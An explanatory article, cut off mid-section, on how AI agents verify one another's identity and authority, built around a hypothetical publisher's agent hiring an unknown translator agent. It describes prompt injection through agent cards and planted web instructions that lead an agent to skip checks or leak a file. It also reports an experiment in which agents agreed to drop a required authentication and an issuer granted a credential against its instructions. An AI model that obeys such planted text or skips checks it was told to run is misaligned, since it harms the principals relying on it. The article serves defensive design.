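# How AI agents can decide whether to trust one another: cryptography, reputation and governance

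## What trust between agents involves

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or organisation with little step-by-step direction. It may book a flight, query a database or commission work. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The agentic web is the part of the internet in which agents with different owners find, instruct and pay one another. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) trace the idea from the multi-agent research of the 1990s through the Semantic Web, a project of the 2000s to label online data so that machines could interpret it. They argue that limited agents held the idea back more than the network did, because software lacked general reasoning until large language models arrived.

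On the agentic web, an agent may deal with another agent (the counterparty) that its principal has never heard of. A person or program then has to decide whether to trust the counterparty.

### The protocols and how widely people use them

Agents with different owners can deal with one another only if they follow a common protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's records. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads measure use only loosely, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. But actual use has grown too. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT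 generated 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in April 2025, lets agents communicate with one another. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an exchange. The remote agent, which offers a service, publishes an agent card, a file that lists what it can do and how a client must identify itself, usually at a standard web address. The client agent reads the card, identifies itself and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, whose status the client can follow until it is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The client sees only what the remote agent sends back, not its reasoning, memory or tools. More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to A2A Protocol's *A New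 Chapter for A2A* (2026), and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

Two more protocols handle payments. With x402, an agent pays for a service during an ordinary web request. The server replies that payment is due and on what terms, the agent signs an authorisation, and an intermediary submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements of what the agent may buy to show whether the principal approved a purchase. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, as it announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now developing the payment specifications.

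ERC-8004 has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. It provides public registries, which are shared lists where anyone can enter an agent and the agent's customers can leave feedback. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based AI markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026.

Some of these totals are a poor guide to how much strangers' agents trade with one another. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis for x402 payments on Base, the blockchain where most of the measured activity takes place. The count stood at roughly 1,500 payments in mid-2025 and had passed 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million such payments, made over 280 days to 23 June 2026, to see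 whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own circle of wallets. In 21 per cent of cases it provably did not, because payer and payee were the same wallet or the money went round in a closed loop. Another 64 per cent passed between wallets in one linked cluster, which might be an operator paying itself or a payment platform's internal bookkeeping. The payments totalled $44.1 million. Ling and colleagues could show that $187,861 of this reached a service they could name, and could not rule out that as much as $20.3 million, less than half the total, was genuine.

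*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in May 2026 only 3 to 15 per cent of entries in ERC-8004 registries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with a declared service address. *Measuring the Agentic Web, Part 1* (Davis, 2026) found that about one in 750 of the million most popular websites publishes information that helps agents find and use what the site offers.

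So the infrastructure has spread faster than open trade between strangers. More than 87 per cent of the payments in the Chainalysis count were also for less than ten cents, so a buyer who misjudges a seller usually loses little. Larger jobs carry more risk, and the communication protocols offer limited help with it. As Xiong and colleagues point out, MCP and A2A define how parties communicate but leave decisions about trust to each application.

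### A manuscript, a stranger and $500

In a hypothetical case, a publisher's agent, P, needs a translator for a confidential manuscript. A firm known to the publisher charges $900, and an unknown agent, T, offers to do the job for $400. If the manuscript leaks, the publisher loses $20,000 and the leaker earns $5,000. T has 20 recorded jobs, with no known leaks. Customers rated 19 of the jobs good and one late.

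Choosing T saves the publisher $500 but exposes it to a loss forty times as large. A leak would earn the other party more than twelve times the fee for honest work.

T's record looks good, but it mainly covers what customers can observe, such as whether a translation reads well and arrives on time. Customers cannot tell whether T's operator kept a copy and sold it, and a publisher whose book leaked might never learn who leaked it. The absence of known leaks is therefore much weaker evidence of T's discretion than its 19 good ratings are of its skill.

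### Trust, trustworthiness and predictability

In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) draw on philosophy to describe trust as something one party places in another for a particular task. For example, A may trust B to translate a recipe but not to keep a secret. The trusting party expects the other to be competent and willing, and could be harmed if that expectation is wrong.

The decision to trust is distinct from the expectation behind it. P has only an estimate of what T will do until it sends the manuscript. Sending it is the act of trust, because the publisher is then vulnerable to what T does. Trustworthiness is T's competence and willingness to do this job, regardless of what P believes. P can misjudge an agent in either direction: it can send the file to one whose operator sells it, or turn away one that would have done the work honestly. The second mistake costs the publisher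 $500, and probably nobody ever notices it. More trust is therefore not a goal in itself. Hu and Rong borrow the philosopher Onora O'Neill's wording of the problem: "how to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy".

Predictability is different from integrity. People can rely on a simple machine because it does the same thing every time, without judging its integrity. An agent that sold every manuscript it received would be predictable, while an honest one might word its translations differently from one day to the next. P will still use past regularity as evidence because it has little other evidence, but regularity on 20 earlier jobs is weaker evidence if none of those files was worth stealing.

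P can assess T's "willingness" without settling the hard question of whether a language model has motives. What T does with the manuscript depends on its principal's intentions, its model and instructions, and anyone else who manages to feed it text. P needs to know how T will behave under all these influences when a leak would be profitable. That behavior can also change overnight if the operator swaps the model or sells the business. Hu and Rong therefore warn against assuming that trust only grows with time, and want ways to withdraw it quickly.

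### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

P deals with other agents only through messages, so it must first check where each message came from and whether anyone has altered it. Cryptography is well suited to this, and most of the methods used here start from a pair of keys. T's operator generates two mathematically linked numbers, publishes one (the public key) and keeps the other (the private key) secret. Publishing the public key is safe because today's computers would take impossibly long to work out the private key from it.

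A digital signature is a string of characters computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can run a check that succeeds only if exactly that message was signed with the matching private key. Suppose T signs the promise "I will translate this for $400 and delete my copy". If someone later changes the price to $600, the check fails. If T's operator denies making the promise, the publisher can show the signature to a court. But the signature is not evidence that T will delete the copy. It also ties the promise to a key, not a person, so a thief who copies the private key can sign as T.

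A hash is a short string, computed from a file, that can be used to identify it. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. P can therefore put the manuscript's hash into its agreement with T and prove afterwards which file the agreement was about. The hash reveals none of the text. Signature software normally signs the hash of a message instead of the message, because the hash is short.

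An agent still needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation that others already rely on, that a given public key belongs to a given name, typically a web address. Browsers check one whenever they open a secure page. Certificates are the most familiar kind of credential, a signed statement by one party, the issuer, about another. Anyone who holds the issuer's public key can check it. Xiong and colleagues note that the web's certificate system authenticates domains but not conduct, and a fraudster can rent a domain for a few dollars.

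P can also use keys to protect the manuscript from eavesdroppers in transit, by encrypting it so that only the holder of T's private key can read it. But T has to decrypt the manuscript to translate it, and encryption doesn't protect the publisher from what T does with the text after that.

### Prompt injection

A message can be authentic and still do damage. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell the two apart. T's agent card might contain a line telling any agent that reads it to choose T and skip further checks. P might comply, and a valid signature on the card would not prevent this.

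T can also leak the manuscript when its operator is honest. It may look up a term on a web page where a third party has planted an instruction to send the current document to some address, and then follow that instruction. Hu and Rong argue that this undermines any form of trust that assumes an agent will stick to its training or its rules. They advise designers to treat everything an agent reads as hostile, and everything it produces as untrusted until something has checked it.

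### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong compared A2A, AP2, ERC-8004 and older academic designs, and sorted the grounds on which one agent might trust another into six:

- Third-party credentials (their term is "Brief"): an issuer signs a statement about who the agent is or what it is fit to do.
- Self-description ("Claim"): the agent's own card sets out its identity, skills and policies, and nobody else has confirmed them.
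- Proof: cryptographic or hardware evidence shows that the agent took a certain action or ran certain software.
- Stake: the agent or its principal deposits money and forfeits it if someone establishes misconduct.
- Reputation: other parties' reports of past dealings add up to a standing that newcomers can consult.
- Constraint: technical limits on what the agent can reach or do cap the harm, whatever the agent is like.

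They conclude that none of the six suffices alone. They judged this by comparing designs, without an experiment, but the manuscript case supports it. A credential may be out of date by the time P reads it. T can write whatever it likes on its card. A proof can confirm that T ran the software it named, but that software may be badly designed. A stake deters only if it exceeds what the leaker would earn and somebody can trace the leak. A reputation lags behind events, and an operator can build one on small jobs in order to exploit it on a large one. Constraint is the most reliable of the six here because T cannot leak a chapter it never received, but withholding a chapter also prevents T from translating it.

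Hu and Rong prefer to combine methods, with stronger evidence as the possible harm rises. They would base high-impact actions on proof and stake, and use credentials and reputation in support. That advice suits some jobs better than others. A computer can check a calculation by running it again, but the quality of a literary translation is partly a matter of taste, and a leak may happen far from any machine that produces proofs.

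### What P has to settle

The order of P's questions matters. For instance, a record of twenty past jobs doesn't help P until P knows that the agent it is talking to did them.

1. Does the party at the other end control the key that belongs to T's claimed identity, and which issuer, if any, vouches for it?
2. On whose behalf does T act, and does its authority cover this job? Has the publisher authorised P to send a confidential file to an outsider?
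3. What software does T run, and what evidence will there be of what it did with the manuscript?
4. How well do 19 good jobs and one late one predict the next job?
5. Did real customers write those ratings, or did T's operator?
6. Is T's good name worth more to its operator than the $5,000 from a leak?
7. Can P, which itself runs on a language model, weigh all this without T's messages swaying it?
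8. How much should P risk: the whole manuscript, a sample chapter, or nothing, with the $900 firm to fall back on?
9. Who keeps watch over the issuers and registries that P has relied on, and if the manuscript leaks, who will trace it and compensate the publisher? P cannot arrange any of that on the spot. The institutions have to be there already.

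## Checking an agent's identity and credentials

P first has to find out whether it is really talking to T. T's agent card and public key don't settle this, because anyone can copy them. P can test whether the other party holds the matching private key by asking it to sign something new. This is authentication, and it goes as follows:

1. P sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before. It has learnt nothing yet.
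2. The other party signs the number together with P's name and sends back the signature.
3. P checks the signature with T's public key. If the check succeeds, P knows that someone used the private key after P sent the challenge.
4. P finds out whose key it is. With a certificate, it checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and the name, and learns that the issuer vouches for the link between the key and T's web address. With an open registry, it may learn only that somebody entered the key there.
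5. P compares the identifier with the one on T's record. If they match, P can connect the 20 past jobs with the party it is talking to now.

T can challenge P in the same way, and has reason to, because it wants to know who will pay.

The fresh number stops an eavesdropper from recording T's reply to an earlier customer and replaying it, because that reply contains the earlier customer's number. The number must also be unpredictable, or an impostor could guess a future number and get T to sign it in advance.

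Freshness alone doesn't stop an impostor who relays messages live. Suppose P contacts an impostor, M, who claims to be T. M opens its own conversation with the real T, presents P's challenge as its own, and passes T's signed answer back to P. To prevent this, T includes in its signed answer the name of the party it believes it is answering, so P would see M's name and end the conversation. However, a thief who has copied T's private key can still pass every check.

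### Ways to run the check

TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, includes an exchange like this, but normally only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates and sign data that includes fresh random numbers. Companies use it between their own programs, often with names from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE name combines a trust domain (the organisation or system that assigns the names) with a path to one program within it. An automated service gives each program a short-lived certificate and replaces it before it expires. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is generalising this approach to workloads, or running pieces of software, in a working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments).

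Mutual TLS suits two programs that connect directly. But many companies put a gateway or load balancer in front of their software that ends the incoming connection and opens another. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, warn that this breaks the chain of identity. P would authenticate T's gateway and have to rely on it for the rest. If P and T are strangers, P also needs to find out which issuer's key to use for T's trust domain, and WIMSE's architecture doesn't specify how. In July 2026, according to IETF minutes, two of the group's members proposed a way to look up the keys.

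Alternatively, T can sign each web message. The signature covers chosen parts of the message, such as a hash of its contents and the token that links T's identifier to its public key. It remains valid when a gateway passes the message on. Kasselman and colleagues also describe proof tokens. An agent signs a new one for each message, and it contains the intended recipient and an expiry time.

Such a signature protects only the parts it covers. For example, the field for a request's path doesn't include the server's name, so a signature that leaves out the server might also be valid on another one. An attacker can also capture a signed message and resend it over a different connection. Receivers guard against this by refusing messages that are addressed to someone else, have expired or carry an identifier they have seen before. Replies need protection too, since an attacker could attach T's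 genuine reply to a different request. At the July meeting, Yaron Sheffer presented a fix in which the signature on the reply includes the random number from the request, but signing replies is optional. When asked whether an attacker could strip the signature off, Sheffer said that depended on how each operator configures its system. P should therefore insist on signed replies before it starts.

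A signed agent card defeats an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address to which clients send their work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains how version 1.0 of the protocol specified how cards are signed. Reordering a card's fields or changing its spacing would change its hash, so the signer first puts the card into a standard form and then signs that. P repeats the conversion, fetches the public key that the signature points to and checks the signature.

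But an impostor can also write a new card, sign it with a new key and point P to that key, and the check will succeed. Ghumare notes that signing secures the card's integrity but not its identity, so P still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. A valid card also doesn't show who is at the other end of the connection, because anyone can copy and resend it. P needs the card to find the address, and a live exchange to check who answers there. Many cards may be unsigned. For example, in AG2, a toolkit for building agents, a server signs its card only if the developer supplies a signer.

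Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) let an agent create its own identifier without asking an authority. The identifier leads to a public document, often on a blockchain or similar shared ledger, that lists the agent's current public keys. The owner can replace a key there without changing the identifier. Because anyone can create a DID, a DID alone doesn't show who its owner is. Verifiable credentials provide that information. In each credential, an issuer signs a claim about the holder of a particular DID. T stores its own credentials and shows P the relevant ones, which P can check without contacting the issuer.

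Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DNS*, base a directory called the NANDA index on this idea. Each agent has a record of at most 120 bytes, which points to a longer signed document, called AgentFacts, that lists the agent's addresses, capabilities and any evaluations. They want outside issuers to sign the capability claims, which a web certificate doesn't cover. T could then show P that a translators' association had tested its German. That would be better evidence than T's own card, if the association exists and tests properly.

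It makes sense for P to combine these methods. It could take T's address from a signed card, connect to it over TLS, require signatures on the messages that make up the agreement, and ask for credentials about anything beyond T's name. For two strangers on the open web, certificates for ordinary web addresses are more practical than the newer schemes because P's software is already set up to accept the certificates' issuers. SPIFFE and WIMSE fit best where both parties belong to one organisation or have already agreed to accept each other's issuers.

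### The case for reusing existing standards

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, wrote their draft because they saw people inventing identity systems for agents from scratch. They think an agent is a workload like any other, and that engineers solved most of the problem years ago. They argue that new protocols would repeat that work and would not fit together. They instead propose AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), a model that arranges existing standards in layers. The bottom layer gives each agent exactly one identifier. The layers above it cover credentials that link the identifier to a key, a way to issue and renew them, authentication, and then authorisation, monitoring and policy. *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article about the draft, summarises the argument as a need to assemble existing standards rather than create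 new ones.

Kasselman and colleagues are particularly critical of static API keys, which many online services use. They call these keys an "antipattern", a common practice that engineers should avoid. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with every request. Anyone who has the string can use it, and the receiving server can't tell the rightful holder from a thief. Because each request contains the secret, it can end up in a server's log, whereas a program that signs its requests never sends its private key. API keys also tend to last for years because replacing them is a nuisance, and they don't identify the agent using them.

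Another of their rules is that the language model inside the agent must never have access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it reveal them. If T's operator follows the rule, a planted instruction may still get T to send the manuscript away, but it can't get T to reveal the key that would let someone else pose as T.

There is some evidence for the fragmentation they complain of. At a June 2026 meeting on OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one program act in another, participants went through seven drafts on delegation alone and found several groups using the same acronym for different things (IETF, 2026). But not everyone accepts the remedy. According to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of another June meeting, Sheffer supported the work but said the draft felt like a shopping list of standards. He couldn't tell whether the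 WIMSE parts would be enough on their own or would need OAuth for critical steps. In July other participants objected to treating agents and workloads as the same thing, and one asked whether an agent with only a client name and a password counts as a workload.

The WIMSE group nevertheless adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 a version under the group's own name, which is still a draft, had replaced it. The case for reuse seems strong for proving control of a key, which is the same for an agent as for any other program. It is weaker for dealings like P's, because most of the mechanisms in AIMS assume that somebody has already decided which issuers to accept, and nobody has done this for P and T.

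### An experiment in which agents exchanged credentials

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) tested the decentralised approach with language-model agents. They simulated two organisations with two agents each and built them with different toolkits, LangChain and AutoGen. In each organisation, one agent issued credentials. The other started with a basic credential that did little more than identify it as an agent of that organisation, and used it to authenticate itself to the issuer and obtain a fuller credential. Agents from the two organisations then used the fuller credentials to authenticate each other over A2A, looking up public keys on a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia.

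Ordinary code made and checked the signatures. The language models handled everything else, including the order of the steps, which the researchers described in written instructions. The researchers used several OpenAI models, and with each one they ran both in-house procedures 100 times and the exchange between organisations 10 times.

In AutoGen, agents using GPT-4.1 almost always completed both the exchange between organisations and the in-house procedure. In LangChain, the same model had a low completion rate despite largely identical instructions. Some agents requested data they had already received. Others authenticated each other and then waited indefinitely. In several cases the model dropped a required field or misspelled a name when passing on a credential, so the signature check failed.

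P would lose time but not the manuscript in those failures, because the agents reached no agreement. Another run was more dangerous. One agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that authentication in one direction was enough. The issuer then granted the credential without the missing authentication, against its instructions. No attacker was involved, and the cryptography had worked.

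The models in this experiment are several generations old, so their completion rates are a poor guide to what current agents would manage. Ten runs per model is also a very small sample for the exchange between organisations, the part most like P's dealings with T. But even a newer model that skipped a check once in 10,000 dealings would be less reliable than ordinary code that cannot skip it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have such code handle credentials, and to leave the model to decide when to start a dialogue, which credentials to share and what the claims in them mean. Ordinary code would also be quicker, since looking up keys and running the cryptographic tools took less than 1 per cent of the time and the models took nearly all the rest.

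### Program, instance, operator or user

"T" could refer to the program that the operator wrote or bought, or to one running copy of it. Hundreds of copies may be running at once, each on a different job, and the copy that handles P's manuscript may start further agents for parts of the work. "T" could also refer to one of those agents, or to the business that runs them all, which may in turn be acting for someone else.

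*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers repeatedly returned to this question at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026. A joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from a single running instance of it. Flanagan thinks the right identifier depends on the purpose. Someone settling liability needs to know which parties took part and what authority they had. A service that only wants to give agents a more convenient format than the one human visitors get may not need to identify the agent at all.

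In the manuscript case the possible answers have quite different uses:

| What the identifier names | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| T's program | Refusing a version with a known fault | Who runs this copy |
| The running instance | Tracing the manuscript to one session and cutting that session off | Past conduct, since an instance started for this job has none |
| A sub-agent | Seeing that T passed a chapter to another agent | Who answers for the sub-agent, unless T's identity comes with it |
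| T's operator | Connecting T with its 20 jobs, and finding someone to sue | Which session or model handled the file |
| The user behind an agent | Letting T check that the publisher stands behind P's order | Whether P is the publisher's only agent, or which one placed the order |

P mainly needs the operator's identity before it hires T, and the instance's identity if something goes wrong afterwards. Today it often gets neither. According to *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a company that hosts agents typically registers once with an OAuth server and runs every agent under that one name, so a service that receives their requests can't tell them apart. If one misbehaves, the service can block all of them or none, and its logs don't show which one was responsible.

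McGuinness proposes that the host, or another party that can vouch for its agents, give each instance its own identifier. This identifier should not come from the instance's key, because operators replace keys routinely, and each replacement would make the agent look new and cut it off from its history. A sub-agent would also present its own evidence, so that a service could see every agent in the chain.

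At the July WIMSE meeting, Karthik Rampalli said that without such evidence, sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from that agent. Two listeners doubted that this needed a new mechanism, because a sub-agent can't use a credential that requires a private key unless somebody gives it the key, and OAuth already has ways to discourage that. The objection is fair for well-built systems, but it doesn't help P find out whether T's system is well built.

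### Issuing, expiry and revocation

To get a credential, an agent sends the issuer its public key and signs the request with the private key, which shows that it holds both. The issuer then checks the claim it will vouch for. For a web certificate, it checks that the applicant controls the domain. In AIMS, it can also check where the software is running and whether anyone has modified it. The issuer then signs a statement that contains the identifier, the public key, the claim and an expiry date. The agent has to renew the credential later, and the issuer can check again then.

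A credential may become unreliable before it expires, for example because a thief copies T's key or the operator sells the business. The issuer can then revoke it, usually by marking it on a public status list that verifiers are supposed to check. This works only if the issuer learns of the problem and updates the list promptly, and P checks a recent copy. If P can't reach the list, which an attacker can cause by blocking the connection, it must either reject an agent that may be honest or accept one whose credential may have been revoked.

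Kasselman and colleagues prefer credentials that expire so soon that revocation matters less. If a thief steals T's key at a random moment and nobody notices, the thief can pose as T for an average of six months with a one-year credential, but only two and a half minutes with a five-minute one. Five-minute credentials require each agent to renew 288 times a day, and an issuer that goes offline for longer than five minutes locks out its honest customers. The advantage also disappears if the thief can renew the credential. McGuinness notes that anyone who can log in to the issuing service can obtain credentials for a key of their own, so the login needs as much protection as the keys.

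Raskar and colleagues combine credentials that last less than five minutes with status lists, and say the design allows revocation in under a second. Expiry alone can't achieve that speed, so it depends on each verifier checking the current status every time. Even then, revocation protects later customers but not a publisher that has already sent its manuscript. If P checks T's credential at 10:00, sends the manuscript at 10:01 and learns of the revocation at 10:03, T already has the text.

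A credential can also fail because it isn't firmly tied to its holder. A bearer credential works for anyone who has a copy, like a cinema ticket. If T's certificate from the translators' association were a bearer credential, M could copy it and show it to P. To prevent this, the issuer puts T's public key or DID in the credential, and P checks that it matches the key used to answer the challenge. P has to check every credential it receives this way, because otherwise M could authenticate as itself and then present T's certificate as its own. McGuinness's draft requires a server that receives two pieces of evidence about an agent to reject them if they contain different keys.

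A mistake about what the credential means is harder to catch. The association may have tested only whether T translates accurately. If P reads "certified translator" as a sign that T is safe with confidential files, P will be wrong even though every signature is valid. P makes the same kind of mistake if it accepts a credential for German legal documents as proof that T can translate a French novel. Fixed formats help, because the issuer has to fill in a field for the task and P's software can compare it with the job. The Berlin design also permits claims in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. Industries then don't have to agree on a common format, but the model could more easily interpret a claim too broadly.

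Claims go out of date as well. McGuinness's draft would let a credential include the name of the model an agent runs. An operator that changes the model must get a new credential, but nobody who receives the old one can tell that the model has changed. When the company that hosts the agent also issues the credential, the claim is just that company's statement about itself.

### Replacing signature schemes

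All these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature. The Berlin prototype and the NANDA index use the Ed25519 signature scheme, and Ghumare's example of card signing uses ES256. A large enough quantum computer could break both by working out private keys from public ones. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published a plan for replacing such schemes, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA, one of the replacement signature schemes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that against ML-DSA itself the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, though the group expects it to improve. NIST (2026) said on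 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies had warned on 2 December of separate discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The review group advises organisations to continue the switch, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems in which they can replace any one scheme quickly. Short-lived credentials make this easier, because an issuer can use a new scheme at the next renewal if verifiers' software supports it. The issuers' keys are a greater worry, because they often last for years, verifiers' software stores the public halves, and anyone who worked out the private half could issue a credential for any agent.

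### Privacy and a lasting record

Others can recognise P by its identifier, just as P recognises T. If P uses the same identifier with translators, printers and libel lawyers, anyone who sees several of those dealings could work out that the publisher is preparing a controversial book, and perhaps when it will appear. Private users have more to lose. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of that agent's dealings would reveal more about the person than a list of the websites they visited, because it would show what they wanted and why.

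One remedy is selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a credential show only some of its contents. The issuer adds a random string to each claim, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The holder reveals the claims it chooses, with their random strings, and the verifier checks that their hashes are in the signed list. Without the random strings, a verifier could guess a hidden claim such as "under 18: no" and test the guess by hashing it. A February 2026 draft on the IETF (2026) site would apply the method to agent cards, so that an agent could show a client only some of its capabilities. SPICE, an IETF working group on credentials, is also working on selective disclosure, according to its co-chair, Flanagan (2026).

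Selective disclosure hides a credential's contents, but the issuer's signature is the same each time, so two services that compare records can see that they dealt with the same holder. The holder can avoid this by using a different identifier and credential for each service. This takes more work from the issuer, which still knows that all the identifiers belong to one customer. McGuinness similarly recommends that an agent instance's identifier last only as long as the task or session, so that it doesn't become a permanent pseudonym for the user.

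Anonymous credentials let an agent prove mathematically that it has an issuer's valid signature on a claim, such as "this agent acts for a registered publisher", without showing the signature. Each proof looks different, so two verifiers can't link proofs from the same agent even if they cooperate, and with suitable schemes the issuer can't either. Revocation is harder because there is no visible serial number to look up on a list, so the agent must also prove that its hidden credential isn't among the revoked ones.

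Looking up an agent can also reveal who is interested in it. If P fetches T's details from T's own server, T learns of the publisher's interest before any negotiation begins. To avoid this, Raskar and colleagues let agents publish a second copy of their details with a third party. They estimate that this adds 30 to 60 milliseconds, and list the feature as only partly specified.

This concealment conflicts with using past conduct as evidence. If T had shown each customer a different, unlinkable identifier, P would find 20 agents with one job each instead of one agent with 20 jobs, and T's operator could abandon the one that delivered late. A seller that wants credit for its record therefore has to accept that others can link its dealings. A buyer usually doesn't need a public record and can reasonably stay private, at least until it leaves a rating. If T's reviewers are all unlinkable, P can't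 tell whether 19 good ratings came from 19 customers or from one.

Some anonymous credentials offer a compromise by giving each holder a fixed pseudonym at each service, different from those used elsewhere. A registry could then see that two ratings came from the same credential without learning whose it was or what else that customer had bought. This stops a holder from using one credential to pose as several customers, but it doesn't stop a person from obtaining several credentials, so the scheme's value depends on how carefully the issuer checks who is applying.

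## Checking whose authority an agent acts on

P and T have now each confirmed that the other party holds the expected key, but not what the other is allowed to do. P could be the publisher's genuine agent and still have no permission to spend $400 or to send a confidential file to an outsider. T's operator may have set T up to quote prices but not to accept orders. Deciding what an authenticated party is allowed to do is called authorisation, and it requires evidence from the agent's principal.

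P should therefore ask for a statement, signed by T's operator, that T may accept orders of this size and may promise on the operator's behalf to delete the manuscript afterwards. Without this statement, the operator could later argue that T had no authority to make that promise.

An agent can prove that it has permission without revealing its principal. The publisher may not want a stranger to know that it is commissioning this book. Its bank could sign a statement that whoever holds P's key may pay up to $400 today. T could then check the bank's signature and confirm that P holds the key, without learning the publisher's name.

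However, some permissions depend on who the principal is. T may send finished translations to customers. If P asks for a translation that T made for a rival publisher, T has to know whom P represents in order to refuse. Engineers call an agent that gets this wrong a confused deputy, because someone has induced it to use its authority on something that belongs to someone else. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, separates the question of whether the agent may do this kind of thing at all from the question of whether its principal is entitled to this particular item. A designer could avoid the second question by giving the agent all of its principal's permissions, but then anyone who hijacked the agent would have those permissions too.

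### Tokens from an authorisation server

Within one organisation, agents are usually given limited authority through OAuth. An employee of the publisher logs in to an authorisation server, a program that issues permissions, and approves P's request. The server gives P a one-time code, which P exchanges for an access token after authenticating itself. P never handles the employee's password. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the token typically identifies the agent, the person or system it acts for, the service that should accept the token, and what the token permits there.

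An access token often works for many transactions, which makes it worth stealing. If a service passes the token among its own programs, a thief might find it in a log and use it to order something else. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the service exchange the access token for a transaction token, which works for only one transaction and becomes invalid if anyone changes the details, such as the amount.

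In OAuth, an agent that wants to pass on part of its authority normally goes back to the server for a narrower token. This lets the publisher set all its rules in one place. But the server has to be online, and outsiders have to trust that it narrowed the authority correctly.

### Passing on part of an agent's authority

Alternatively, each agent can sign the next token itself, so the tokens form a chain that others can check. Suppose the publisher authorises P to spend up to $400 on translation today, and P uses a payment agent, Q, to pay T. The publisher's bank checks the chain before it releases the money.

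1. The publisher signs a token that contains P's public key, the $400 limit, the purpose and an expiry time of midnight. The token lets P delegate once.
2. P signs a second token for Q. It contains Q's public key, a hash of the first token and narrower terms: $400, to T, for this order, by 6 pm. Q may not delegate further.
3. Q signs a payment request that includes a fresh random number from the bank, and sends it with both tokens.
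4. The bank checks the first token with the publisher's public key, which it has on file. It takes P's key from that token to check the second, and Q's key from the second to check the request. It doesn't need to have heard of P or Q before.
5. The bank compares the terms. The second token must not be wider than the first in any respect, and the request must fit the second.

The bank would reject each of these changes:

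| Change | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| Q alters the publisher's token from $400 to $4,000 | The publisher's signature no longer matches |
| P signs a token that lets Q spend $600 | $600 is more than P's own limit |
| Q asks to pay M instead of T | P's token permits payment only to T |
| Q leaves out P's token and presents the publisher's alone | The publisher's token contains P's key, and Q can't sign with it |
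| A thief copies both tokens and sends a request | The thief doesn't have Q's private key |
| Q sends the request tomorrow | Both tokens have expired |

The $600 token is the easiest of these to miss because every signature in that chain is valid. A program that checked the signatures but didn't compare the limits would pay.

Even a careful comparison can miss violations. If Q sends two requests for $400, each fits the chain. The same happens if P signs one $400 token for Q and another for a second payment agent. Anyone can copy a token, so to enforce a limit on total spending, the bank would have to record how much it has already paid out under the publisher's token. The bank also can't tell whether T translates, so the words "on translation" restrict P only if someone can determine whether the order is for translation.

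This chain doesn't give P permission to send the manuscript. The publisher has to grant that permission separately, and can best enforce it at its own file server. Once P has the file, outsiders have little reason to stop P from passing it on.

### AP2's mandates

The payment protocol AP2 uses signed authorisations called mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with someone from the publisher present would go like this:

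1. P negotiates the order with T, and T signs it.
2. P passes the order to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls without a language model.
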